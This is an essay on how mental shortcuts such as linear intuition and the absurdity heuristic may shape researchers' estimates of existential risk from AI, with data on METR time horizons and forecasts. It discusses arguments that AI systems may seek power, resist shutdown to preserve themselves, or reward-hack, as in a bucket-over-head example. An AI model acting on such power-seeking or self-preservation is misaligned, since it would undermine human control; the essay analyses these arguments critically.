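# Cognitive heuristics in expert judgements of AI risk, and how machine learning and safety researchers compare

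## What a heuristic is, and which researchers are being compared

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Shoppers use one when they take a high price as a sign of quality. Psychologists have studied for half a century when such shortcuts help and when they mislead, and their findings bear on a dispute among AI researchers. Some think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Others find this implausible. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability of such an outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI for policymakers, attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy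 them.

Experts' expectations about AI risk come partly from argument and perhaps partly from mental shortcuts. Machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers might also use different shortcuts, which would help to explain any gap between their estimates of the risk.

### Two schools of research on heuristics

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recount in *Homo Heuristicus* that Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people look for a good-enough option instead of the best one. They also describe how AI researchers used heuristics to make computers smart at problems, such as chess, that no machine can solve exactly. The emphasis shifted to error in the 1970s, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a series of experiments on the mistakes that these shortcuts cause.

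Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explain the idea with an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. The rule has some validity, since distant things do look blurrier, but it makes objects seem farther away than they are on a hazy day and nearer on a clear one. This kind of error is called a bias, which is a systematic error that a heuristic produces where it does not fit the case. "Systematic" means that the error runs in a predictable direction, so an experimenter can look for it.

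In one of their experiments, participants read short personality sketches of people from a supposedly random sample of 100 professionals, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants were told that the sample held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the starting odds multiplied by the weight of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups read the same sketches, so their odds should have differed by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, but they gave practically the same answers. Apparently they answered the easier question of how much each person resembled a typical engineer, and ignored the mix of professions. Participants who had no sketch used the mix correctly, but when the sketch contained no useful information, both groups estimated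 the probability at 50 per cent.

Expertise gives limited protection against errors in judgement. Tversky and Kahneman report that people with extensive statistical training avoid elementary mistakes but make similar ones in more intricate problems, at least when they judge by intuition. This matters because most people in the AI dispute know a good deal of statistics.

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study when a shortcut does better than a fuller analysis. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define heuristics as efficient mental processes that ignore part of the information, and hold that only evidence can settle how well they work in an uncertain world. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the example of a decision tree that sorts incoming heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heartbeat.

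Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities has more inhabitants, someone using the rule goes through the cues they know, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, starting with the cue that most often gives the right answer. They stop at the first cue on which the cities differ and pick the city that cue favours. Across 20 studies, take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately because some of what regression had fitted was noise.

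The two schools partly agree. Tversky and Kahneman call heuristics "quite useful" in general, and Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that each one fails in some environments. Both positions imply that a conclusion isn't wrong just because someone used a heuristic to reach it. Someone has to check the heuristic against outcomes, as the city studies did, which can't be done for a catastrophe that has never happened. Gigerenzer and Brighton also complain that the research of the 1970s replaced step-by-step models with one-word labels such as "availability". Much of the vocabulary in the AI debate is open to the same complaint. Saying that someone rejected a claim because it sounded absurd doesn't explain which features made it sound absurd or what else the person considered.

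### The case for AI risk, and why it invites shortcuts

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version of the case for existential risk from AI, a six-step argument by Joe Carlsmith about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith argues that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic, meaning roughly that they pursue goals in the world, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. He further argues that it will be much harder to build systems whose goals fit human intentions than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. On his account, some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, this will scale up until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The middle of the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the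 idea that very different goals give a system the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals for as long as it exists, and loses all of it when it ceases to exist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, adds that humans could threaten a system's survival or supply of resources, which creates a strong possibility of conflict even if its assigned goal has nothing to do with humans.

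Thorstad agrees that power would help with a wide range of goals. But the argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he denies that this follows. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same objection about self-preservation. An agent has several goals of different weights, so the usefulness of survival for one of them does not show that the agent will probably pursue survival.

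Well-informed readers could also disagree about the evidence from existing systems. Thorstad discusses cases such as an agent that was rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. He says that no known system that learned the wrong goal is nearly as misaligned as the argument requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. Bengio and his co-authors think that controlled tests already show dangerous sub-goals emerging.

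Most people who hold an opinion on AI risk have, understandably, not worked through the whole argument. It is long, each step draws on a different specialism, and working researchers have limited time. They also have little experience to guide their intuition. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein argue that how far to trust an expert's hunch depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its regularities. A nurse who senses that an infant is falling ill has seen many sick infants, but nobody has comparable experience of civilisations building advanced AI.

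The other difficulty is a lack of feedback. Tversky and Kahneman note that people could discover errors in their own probability judgements by keeping a tally and finding, say, that only half of the events to which they gave a 90 per cent chance came true. A forecaster can keep such a tally for rain, but not for a one-off event that, in the worst case, leaves no survivors.

Four shortcuts could lead someone to dismiss the case for AI risk, or to put off thinking about it. Linear intuition is the tendency to expect a quantity to grow by equal amounts when it actually grows by equal ratios. A saver who deposits 1,000 pounds at 7 per cent may expect to earn 70 pounds a year and have 3,100 pounds after thirty years, but compound interest would bring the total to about 7,600. The absurdity heuristic is the tendency to judge a claim false because it sounds bizarre or resembles fiction. Most people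 apply it to emails from strangers who offer them a share of a fortune. Institutional trust means relying on companies, governments or the scientific community to notice and manage a danger, as airline passengers do when they board without asking about the engines. Status quo bias is the habit of favouring the present state, or expecting it to last, more than the evidence warrants. For example, someone who lives by a river may buy no flood insurance because their house has never flooded.

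The people who delete the email are nearly always right, and so are the passengers. It is still unclear whether AI resembles those cases or the river. Other shortcuts raise estimates, such as judging an event likely because it is easy to picture.

### Two groups that overlap

A machine learning researcher is someone who publishes or works on machine learning, whatever their view of its risks. A safety researcher is someone whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI systems. The same person can be both, as Bengio is. Thorstad lists him with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the AI pioneers who have voiced significant concern, and his 2025 paper with co-authors is safety research. The overlap extends beyond prominent researchers. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which every participant, including the safety researchers,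 had graduate coursework or professional experience in machine learning.

Comparisons therefore tend to sort people by their current job, which creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who join a group differ from those who don't. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous has an extra reason to take a job in safety. If the most worried tenth of machine learning researchers did so next year, average worry among those remaining would fall without anyone changing their mind or using a shortcut.

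Selection can affect the surveys too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts over several rounds, cautions that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, suggests that AI researchers' estimates could be too high or too low. Appreciating the technical difficulties might raise them, while career choice and a feeling that the problems are tractable might lower them. These caveats don't give the size of the possible distortions, but they are reason enough to doubt that a difference between the two groups reflects how their members think.

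### What would show that a heuristic is at work

A researcher's P(doom) does not show whether they relied on a shortcut. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, each stated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so the probabilities multiply. A researcher who gives every step 90 per cent arrives at 53 per cent, while a colleague who gives every step 60 per cent arrives at just under 5. Both think each step more likely than not, and both may have reasoned with care. A third person may say 5 per cent because the idea reminds them of a film. High numbers are no more informative, since a person can reach one through a close reading of the arguments or through a single vivid scenario.

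The best evidence would be a direct test of the shortcut. The experiment with engineers and lawyers is a good model, because Tversky and Kahneman changed something that should have altered the answers and the answers stayed the same. An experimenter could also change something that should make no difference. To test for the absurdity heuristic, they could describe the same AI scenario to some researchers in dry technical prose and to others in the language of science fiction, then compare the estimates. To test for linear intuition, they could ask researchers to continue a series that grows by a constant ratio. The series test would show only that a person makes the error, and a further step would have to connect the error to their view of AI. No known study has tested all four shortcuts directly in both groups.

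Surveys mostly offer proxy items, which are statements that give indirect evidence of a heuristic without measuring it. For example, someone who agrees that "AI companies will fix dangerous systems before release" may be trusting institutions out of habit, or may equally be drawing on a year spent in a company's testing team. The survey records only the agreement, so attributing it to a heuristic is an inference.

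Interviews give better evidence of heuristics because people explain their reasons in their own words. A researcher who says that AI takeover "sounds like science fiction" has at least mentioned the feature that the heuristic would rely on. But people are not good at reporting how they reached a judgement. In experiments where an irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it, participants confidently deny that it had any effect. People can also give a reason just to end a conversation politely.

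Persuasion experiments give people an argument or a text and measure whether their views change. If a clear explanation of instrumental convergence changes a researcher's estimate, the researcher may not have known the argument before. If the estimate stays the same, they may be using a mental shortcut to dismiss the argument, or they may have considered it and found it weak. A change can also be misleading. The Harvard study warns that people who had just heard a talk on existential risk may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates.

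Motives are an alternative explanation for all of this evidence. Tversky and Kahneman distinguish the biases they study from wishful thinking and the effects of rewards and penalties, and several of those biases persisted when participants earned money for correct answers. A machine learning researcher whose salary depends on AI progress has a reason to think AI is safe, while a safety researcher whose funding depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to think the danger is serious. These motives could distort their judgement without any of the four shortcuts.

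## Expecting AI to progress in a straight line

A quantity that starts at a grows linearly if it gains the same amount b in every period, reaching a + bt after t periods. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor r in every period, reaching a × r^t. If something measures 1 this year and 2 next year, both formulas fit, with b = 1 or r = 2. After ten years, linear growth gives 11 and exponential growth gives 1,024. People often describe exponential growth by its doubling time d, which turns the exponential formula into a × 2^(t/d).

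Linear intuition therefore causes small errors at first and large ones later. A researcher with this intuition would think dangerous AI systems were much further away than the trend implied, and might see no hurry to study the arguments about them. Psychologists and economists have measured this error, called exponential growth bias, in students, borrowers and people estimating the spread of a disease. Those findings don't establish whether AI researchers make the same error when they think about AI.

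### Experiments on exponential growth

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first psychological experiment on the problem. They showed participants five yearly values of a growing quantity, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half the correct value.

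The answers fitted a simple model, which Wagenaar and Timmers summarise in a 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If the true growth factor is e^b, people behave as though it were α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In the example above, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a participant multiplies by about 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and ends up near 400. Participants who filled in the series year by year kept using the same multiplier, so their forecasts were not quite straight lines. They had grasped that the quantity multiplies but badly underestimated how fast.

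Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and criticises later researchers for citing it without checking. But there is other evidence for the bias. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. The average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 per cent. When the researchers corrected the error, support for social distancing rose, so misjudging how fast a danger is growing can affect how people think it should be handled.

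Exponential growth bias can also affect people's finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which interviewers asked how much it would cost in total to repay a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. For someone who answers $1,200, the true rate is about 35 per cent a year, not the 20 per cent they may be tempted to give, because the borrower repays some of the loan every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, and Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that they also had lower net worth. These are correlations, although Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households.

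AI researchers know more mathematics than most people, but the evidence is mixed on whether such knowledge helps people judge exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 participants extended linear trends in scatterplots accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. Mathematical knowledge reduced the error, as did a logarithmic scale, which turns an exponential curve into a straight line. However, Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) reported that expertise made little or no difference. Knowing about the bias may not help much either, since Schonger and Sele (2020) reported that people recognised the tendency when asked and still showed it.

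The way growth is presented makes a clearer difference. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele told some participants that a disease was growing by 26 per cent a day. Their median estimate was 15,000 cases, when the right answer was about a million, and 90 per cent of them showed the bias. Others heard that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth. Their median estimate was 256,000, and 67 per cent showed the bias. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar reduced the error by using series that fall instead of rise, but even then only about a quarter of the people who saw numbers extended the series correctly.

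More information can make the estimates worse. In the 1978 experiment, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students at Leiden several series to continue, with 20 seconds for each. Some students saw a series as three numbers (3, 20, 148), and others saw the same growth as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). The students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this on the theory that people look at the first few differences in a series, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together.

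Machine learning researchers have some protection from this bias because they often plot progress on logarithmic scales and discuss it in doubling times. But they also see every small improvement as it comes out, which might lower their expectations, as the extra numbers did in Leiden. No known experiment shows which influence is stronger. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) say that people extrapolate linearly even when the data are exponential, and they apply this to AI without testing it.

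### A worked example with AI time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure of AI progress called the 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where "length" means how long a human expert would take. It isn't the length of time for which a model can work alone. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of them against the clock, runs each model on each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to

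p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. If β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of success on a task a quarter as long as its horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. Someone predicting later results from these two alone could fit a straight line, which rises by about 0.94 minutes a day, or an exponential, which doubles about every 89 days. The table compares both predictions with METR's figures for two later Anthropic models, in minutes.

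| Model and release date | Straight line | Exponential | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 316 | 500 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 385 | 880 | 719 |

The linear prediction is almost exactly right for November. For February, it is little more than half of METR's figure, while the exponential prediction is about 22 per cent too high. Neither result is strong evidence, because METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes both predictions. The starting points are also uncertain, since the interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

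The February figure depends heavily on how METR calculates it. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 719 minutes to 431, which is much closer to the line. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's analysis suggests that the drop came from a few tasks that have a large influence on the result. The two rows of the table are also not quite comparable, because the figure for Opus 4.6 includes METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its curve fitting and the January figures don't. This correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

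How long the tasks take humans is uncertain too. METR had measured this for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the main researchers behind the measure writes that many people overstate its precision.

The pattern is clearer over a longer period. METR's figure for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes. A straight line from there to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would predict only 82 minutes for November 2025, well below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.5. An exponential through the same two models would predict about 178 minutes, which is also low but just inside the interval. In a more thorough comparison, using models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted far better than a line. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the online forum LessWrong,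 also accepts the trend over several years but says that the measurements are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Another LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

Forecasts that assume exponential growth still vary widely depending on the period used to estimate the growth rate. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Starting from a horizon of 320 minutes, a year of growth would lead to about 19 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 91 hours at the fastest. METR can't currently check horizons this long, and has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

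### How experts' forecasts have fared

Experts' own forecasts are better evidence about experts than the behaviour of psychology students. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from AI experts and from generalist forecasters with strong records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For example, the median expert forecast a 2026 score of 14 per cent on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, but AI systems reached 33 per cent. The comparison is rough because the score and the forecast may not refer to the same set of problems.

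Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that the experts were thinking linearly. They may have been cautious, since wrongly predicting a dramatic jump may look more foolish than wrongly predicting modest progress, a mistake many others will have made too. Or they may have extended an exponential whose doubling time then became shorter, which is why the exponential from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out too low. A benchmark score also can't exceed 100 per cent, so neither a line nor an exponential can describe it for long.

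An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking each expert for forecasts at several evenly spaced dates. Forecasts that rise by equal amounts would suggest linear intuition, at least for a quantity with no upper limit, such as the time horizon. Forecasts that rise by too small a constant ratio would resemble the error in Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, but could also reflect a considered view that growth will slow. The experimenter could then give some experts the past growth as a yearly percentage and others the same growth as a doubling time, as Schonger and Sele did with the disease. If the two groups' forecasts differed, the format would be influencing the experts, which caution alone would not explain. A cautious forecaster should also guess low for quantities that grow slowly, where linear intuition causes little error.

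The published result includes none of this detail. It is also the median of a mixed panel, so it can't show whether machine learning researchers underestimate progress more than safety researchers do. It is similarly unclear whether late forecast dates for human-level AI, and survey answers that existing methods will not achieve it, come from linear intuition or from a technical judgement about what current methods can do.

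### The dispute over extending the curve

Some people who expect slower progress understand exponential growth but think this exponential will end. Bacteria in a dish, for example, double until they run short of food. Such growth often follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then bends and levels off. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A sceptic can accept both reasons and reply that the data would look the same if growth were going to slow in a year.

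*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, estimates that horizons have been growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By then, according to the post, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, will take up a sizeable part of spending on computing power. A company can't multiply its spending on something several times over once it already takes up a large share of the budget.

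Sceptics also doubt that test results translate into real-world power. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. Ordinary work involves other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has written down. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Carlsmith's argument for existential risk also depends on much more than capability. A system that could do a month of programming might have no tendency to seek power, and its time horizon doesn't measure that tendency.

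Extending a curve is also a heuristic. It replaces the hard question of what causes progress, and whether those causes will last, with the easier one of where the line on a chart is heading. Someone who extends METR's trend on a logarithmic chart is extending a straight line, much as participants in Ciccione and colleagues' experiment did successfully. The resulting forecast depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as which test to plot and which start date to use. *How to game the METR plot*, also on LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

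These are good objections to a confident forecast, although they give less support to the view that AI will stay roughly as it is. Exponential growth does end, but what matters for safety is how capable systems are when it does. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours would take just under four more doublings, or about eleven months at METR's fastest rate and two years at its slowest. Anyone relying on a slowdown needs a reason to expect it within that time, beyond the fact that all exponentials end.

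The gap between tests and real work may also represent a shorter delay than it appears to. If a model's horizon on messy work is an eighth of its horizon on METR's tasks, and that ratio stays the same, real-world ability follows the same curve three doublings later, or nine to nineteen months. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, which is some evidence that the ratio is stable.

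Extrapolation is a shortcut, but Gigerenzer's school would judge it by how well it has predicted outcomes. In March 2025 METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 over the next nine months, and a straight line would have predicted less. According to METR, horizons grew about sixfold. In this case the simple rule underestimated the growth, and careful people who expected the trend to fade would have underestimated it more.

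That record covers only a few years and one kind of task. The strongest remaining doubt is whether the ratio between performance on tests and performance on real work will stay the same. If companies get better at training models for whatever they can score automatically, horizons on METR's tasks could keep doubling while performance on messier work improves slowly. A researcher who expects this could project the exponential trend correctly and still predict little change outside the laboratory. If that forecast is wrong, exponential growth bias would not be the reason.

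## Rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd

A researcher could accept every exponential trend in the data and still dismiss an AI takeover because it sounds like the plot of a film. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since 2001, suggested in a 2007 blog post that this "absurdity heuristic" might be the reverse of representativeness, or judging by resemblance, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers. People using the absurdity heuristic doubt that a cause will have an effect unlike its typical ones. Human extinction seems an implausible effect of computers because they have so far produced things like spreadsheets and chess moves.

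Availability, another of Tversky and Kahneman's shortcuts, may contribute. It means judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember an example of human extinction.

Yudkowsky accepts that the absurdity heuristic is usually right, since most objects don't fall upwards. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Yudkowsky's list of the circumstances in which it misleads people. They may know an underlying law that overrides appearances, as when a physicist calculates that a helium balloon will rise. They may ignore abstract evidence, such as the results of a study, because the conclusion sounds wrong. Or the world may change so much that what seems normal today is a poor guide, which Yudkowsky thinks is usual over fifty years. One of his examples is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whose accusers in 1913 called it "absurd"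 to say that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

He also claims that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by using the heuristic. That is much harder to establish, because people mostly remember the absurd-sounding predictions that came true, like de Forest's, and a fair test would also have to count the ones that failed.

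### Films and prophecies

A person can form an impression of AI risk before hearing any argument for it. Rob Bensinger's *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* (2023) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky suggests that the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of prophecies, novels and films, so they think about extinction differently from an epidemic or a war. Someone who associates AI takeover with prophecies will also remember that earlier predictions of doom failed.

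People can be right to doubt an idea because it sounds like a film. Suppose that one idea in ten is true, that one in ten would make a good film, and that the two are unrelated. If people only hear of ideas that are true or would make a good film, then out of 1,000 ideas they hear of 190, of which 100 (53 per cent) are true. Only 10 of the 100 that would make a good film are true, so learning that an idea would make a good film should lower a listener's confidence in it from 53 per cent to 10 per cent.

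However, 10 per cent is also the chance the idea had before anyone heard of it. The film explains why the idea reached the listener, so hearing it is no longer evidence that it is true, but the film doesn't make the idea less likely than it was at the start. And if the listener heard about AI risk from Bengio, who has studied the technology for decades, the film doesn't explain why he believes it.

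Sceptics do use films as an objection. According to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, some people accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, of "Hollywood paranoia". It is less clear whether associations with films change anyone's beliefs. Researchers writing for the political science site Good Authority found that calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't affect how much the general public opposed them. AI researchers judging a prediction might react differently.

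### Eight reasons not to listen

In 2019 David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on safety, published a list of eight heuristics that the case for AI takeover fails. He thought that many machine learning researchers dismissed the risk because they had never given it serious attention, and that "on some level" they might be right not to. Researchers come across far more claims than they have time to evaluate, so they have to screen them by some quicker method. The case for AI risk fails many heuristics that Krueger considers powerful and accurate, and at first glance its supporters can look like people who think the Earth is flat.

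Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that he still found six of the eight "quite compelling" even after learning the arguments, and that all six made him distinctly more sceptical of AI risk.

| Krueger's heuristic | What a newcomer might think | Among Shah's six? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, not experts | Only celebrities and cranks are worried | No |
| Past alarms about technology | Every invention had its doomsayers, and life got better | Yes |
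| No concrete threat model | Nobody can explain how it would happen | Yes |
| Science fiction | Hollywood came up with this | No |
| Not testable | No experiment could prove it wrong | Yes |
| Too extreme | Reality is usually more mundane | Yes |
| No basis in experience | The systems I train are stupid | Yes |
| Too far off | Nobody can foresee the problems of future systems | Yes |

The two that Shah leaves out are about where the idea came from. Someone who has read Carlsmith's six steps can judge those steps directly, so it matters little that the idea appeared in Hollywood films first. The other six are mostly about the prediction itself, so they still matter to someone who has read the arguments. "Too extreme" is close to a pure form of the absurdity heuristic, and Shah gives it weight although he works on AI safety. A researcher who calls the prediction extreme may therefore know the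 arguments well.

Some of the entries combine a good reason with a bad one. One reader of Krueger's post separated two versions of "not testable". The first is that good work is difficult because researchers get little feedback on a problem they have only one chance to solve, a concern that had kept the reader out of AI safety for years. The second is that people should only trust claims that someone has already verified, which would rule out any warning they need to act on before they can check it. Another reader, who claimed to be one of the more senior safety researchers, complained that Krueger had written some of the heuristics as strawmen. For example, he knew that experts had voiced concern as well as outsiders.

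Other reasons for finding the claim absurd have become weaker. In 2019 a researcher could fairly describe the systems they trained as "dumb as doorknobs", in Krueger's phrase. That description is hard to apply to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour time horizon. Carlsmith has also given a step-by-step account of how a takeover could happen, although Thorstad disputes it. A claim that sounds absurd only because it is unfamiliar should sound less absurd with experience, but a researcher who rejected it in 2019 may never have reconsidered it.

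Krueger was giving his impression of his colleagues and had no data on how many used each heuristic. Field later found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk, which fits Krueger's account. But the same pattern would appear if people stopped reading once an early argument failed to convince them. The people familiar with the subject would then mostly be those the early arguments had convinced, even if those arguments were bad.

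### Turning "it is ridiculous" into an argument

Someone who calls AI takeover ridiculous may have unstated reasons. One writer has tried to spell them out, while finding the arguments for AI risk at least as strong. The first is that the total value of what humans consume has tended to rise for about 12,000 years despite many disasters, and an existential catastrophe would end that trend. Another is that clever theories often fail in ways that nobody expected. The people who promote them may also gain donations or status by convincing others, and they do much of their arguing online, where bad news gets more than its share of attention.

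The trend is less reassuring than it looks, because the curve that fits it keeps getting steeper and has no value from 2047 onwards. It therefore can't describe a future that carries on as normal. The rest of the case depends on how far anyone should trust a persuasive argument for a strange conclusion. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this from estimated probabilities.

Suppose that a researcher hears 10,000 predictions that all sound as absurd as AI takeover, and that 1 per cent of them are true. When a prediction is true, there is an 80 per cent chance that it comes with an argument in which she can find no fault. When it is false, the chance is 10 per cent. She will hear 80 persuasive arguments for true predictions and 990 for false ones. In terms of odds,

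odds after the argument = (1/99) × (0.80/0.10) = 8/99

which is a probability of about 7.5 per cent. More than nine in ten of the persuasive arguments she hears are for false conclusions. Even so, hearing one should make her think the prediction over seven times as likely as she did before.

These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

| Change to the example | Chance that the prediction is true |
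|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| True predictions always come with a persuasive argument | 9.2% |
| Only 0.1 per cent of the predictions are true | 0.8% |
| 1 per cent of false predictions come with a persuasive argument | 45% |
| 40 per cent of false predictions do | 2% |
| 80 per cent of false predictions do | 1% |

Raising the share of true predictions that come with a persuasive argument would hardly help, because it is already 80 per cent. A tenfold change in the starting odds, or in the share of false predictions that come with a persuasive argument, changes the final odds tenfold. The researcher can lower the second of these by checking the arguments. If she spent a month on each one, and this led her to reject nine in ten of the arguments for false predictions and none of those for true ones, the share would fall from 10 per cent to 1 and her estimate would rise to 45 per cent. Two people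 who start with the same low expectation could therefore end up at 1 per cent and 45 per cent, depending only on how easily a false argument would fool them.

### When the shortcut works

In the table's last row, false predictions come with persuasive arguments as often as true ones, so a persuasive argument is no evidence that a prediction is true. Alexander describes being in this position in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology think. He thinks refusing every "weird" belief is a sensible defence for people whom a skilled talker could persuade of anything, but it stops them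 from discovering that a belief everyone holds is false.

He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except when judging notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Machine learning researchers are somewhere in between. They can judge claims about training and capabilities well, but instrumental convergence is as much a question of philosophy and economics, where a bad argument might fool them more easily.

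The shortcut is useful for screening. In the example, spending a month on each of the 10,000 predictions would take over 800 years, and 99 per cent of that time would go on false ones. The case for using the shortcut weakens once somebody competent has checked the claim. Krueger similarly thinks that machine learning researchers shouldn't refuse to consider AI risk when someone they respect presents a well-made case, but he is unsure whether they have any duty to consider it if they have only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk.

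Nobody can avoid the shortcut entirely. In his other essay, Alexander defends having mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but he would have had to assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else, and his only support for that would be that the alternative is absurd. Every argument has to stop somewhere, and Alexander's rule is that a writer may stop at "that's absurd" if the readers already agree, but not when claiming to settle a dispute. AI risk is such a dispute. For people thinking alone, he suggests keeping a record of predictions. If events that someone gave a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, that person is dismissing things too quickly.

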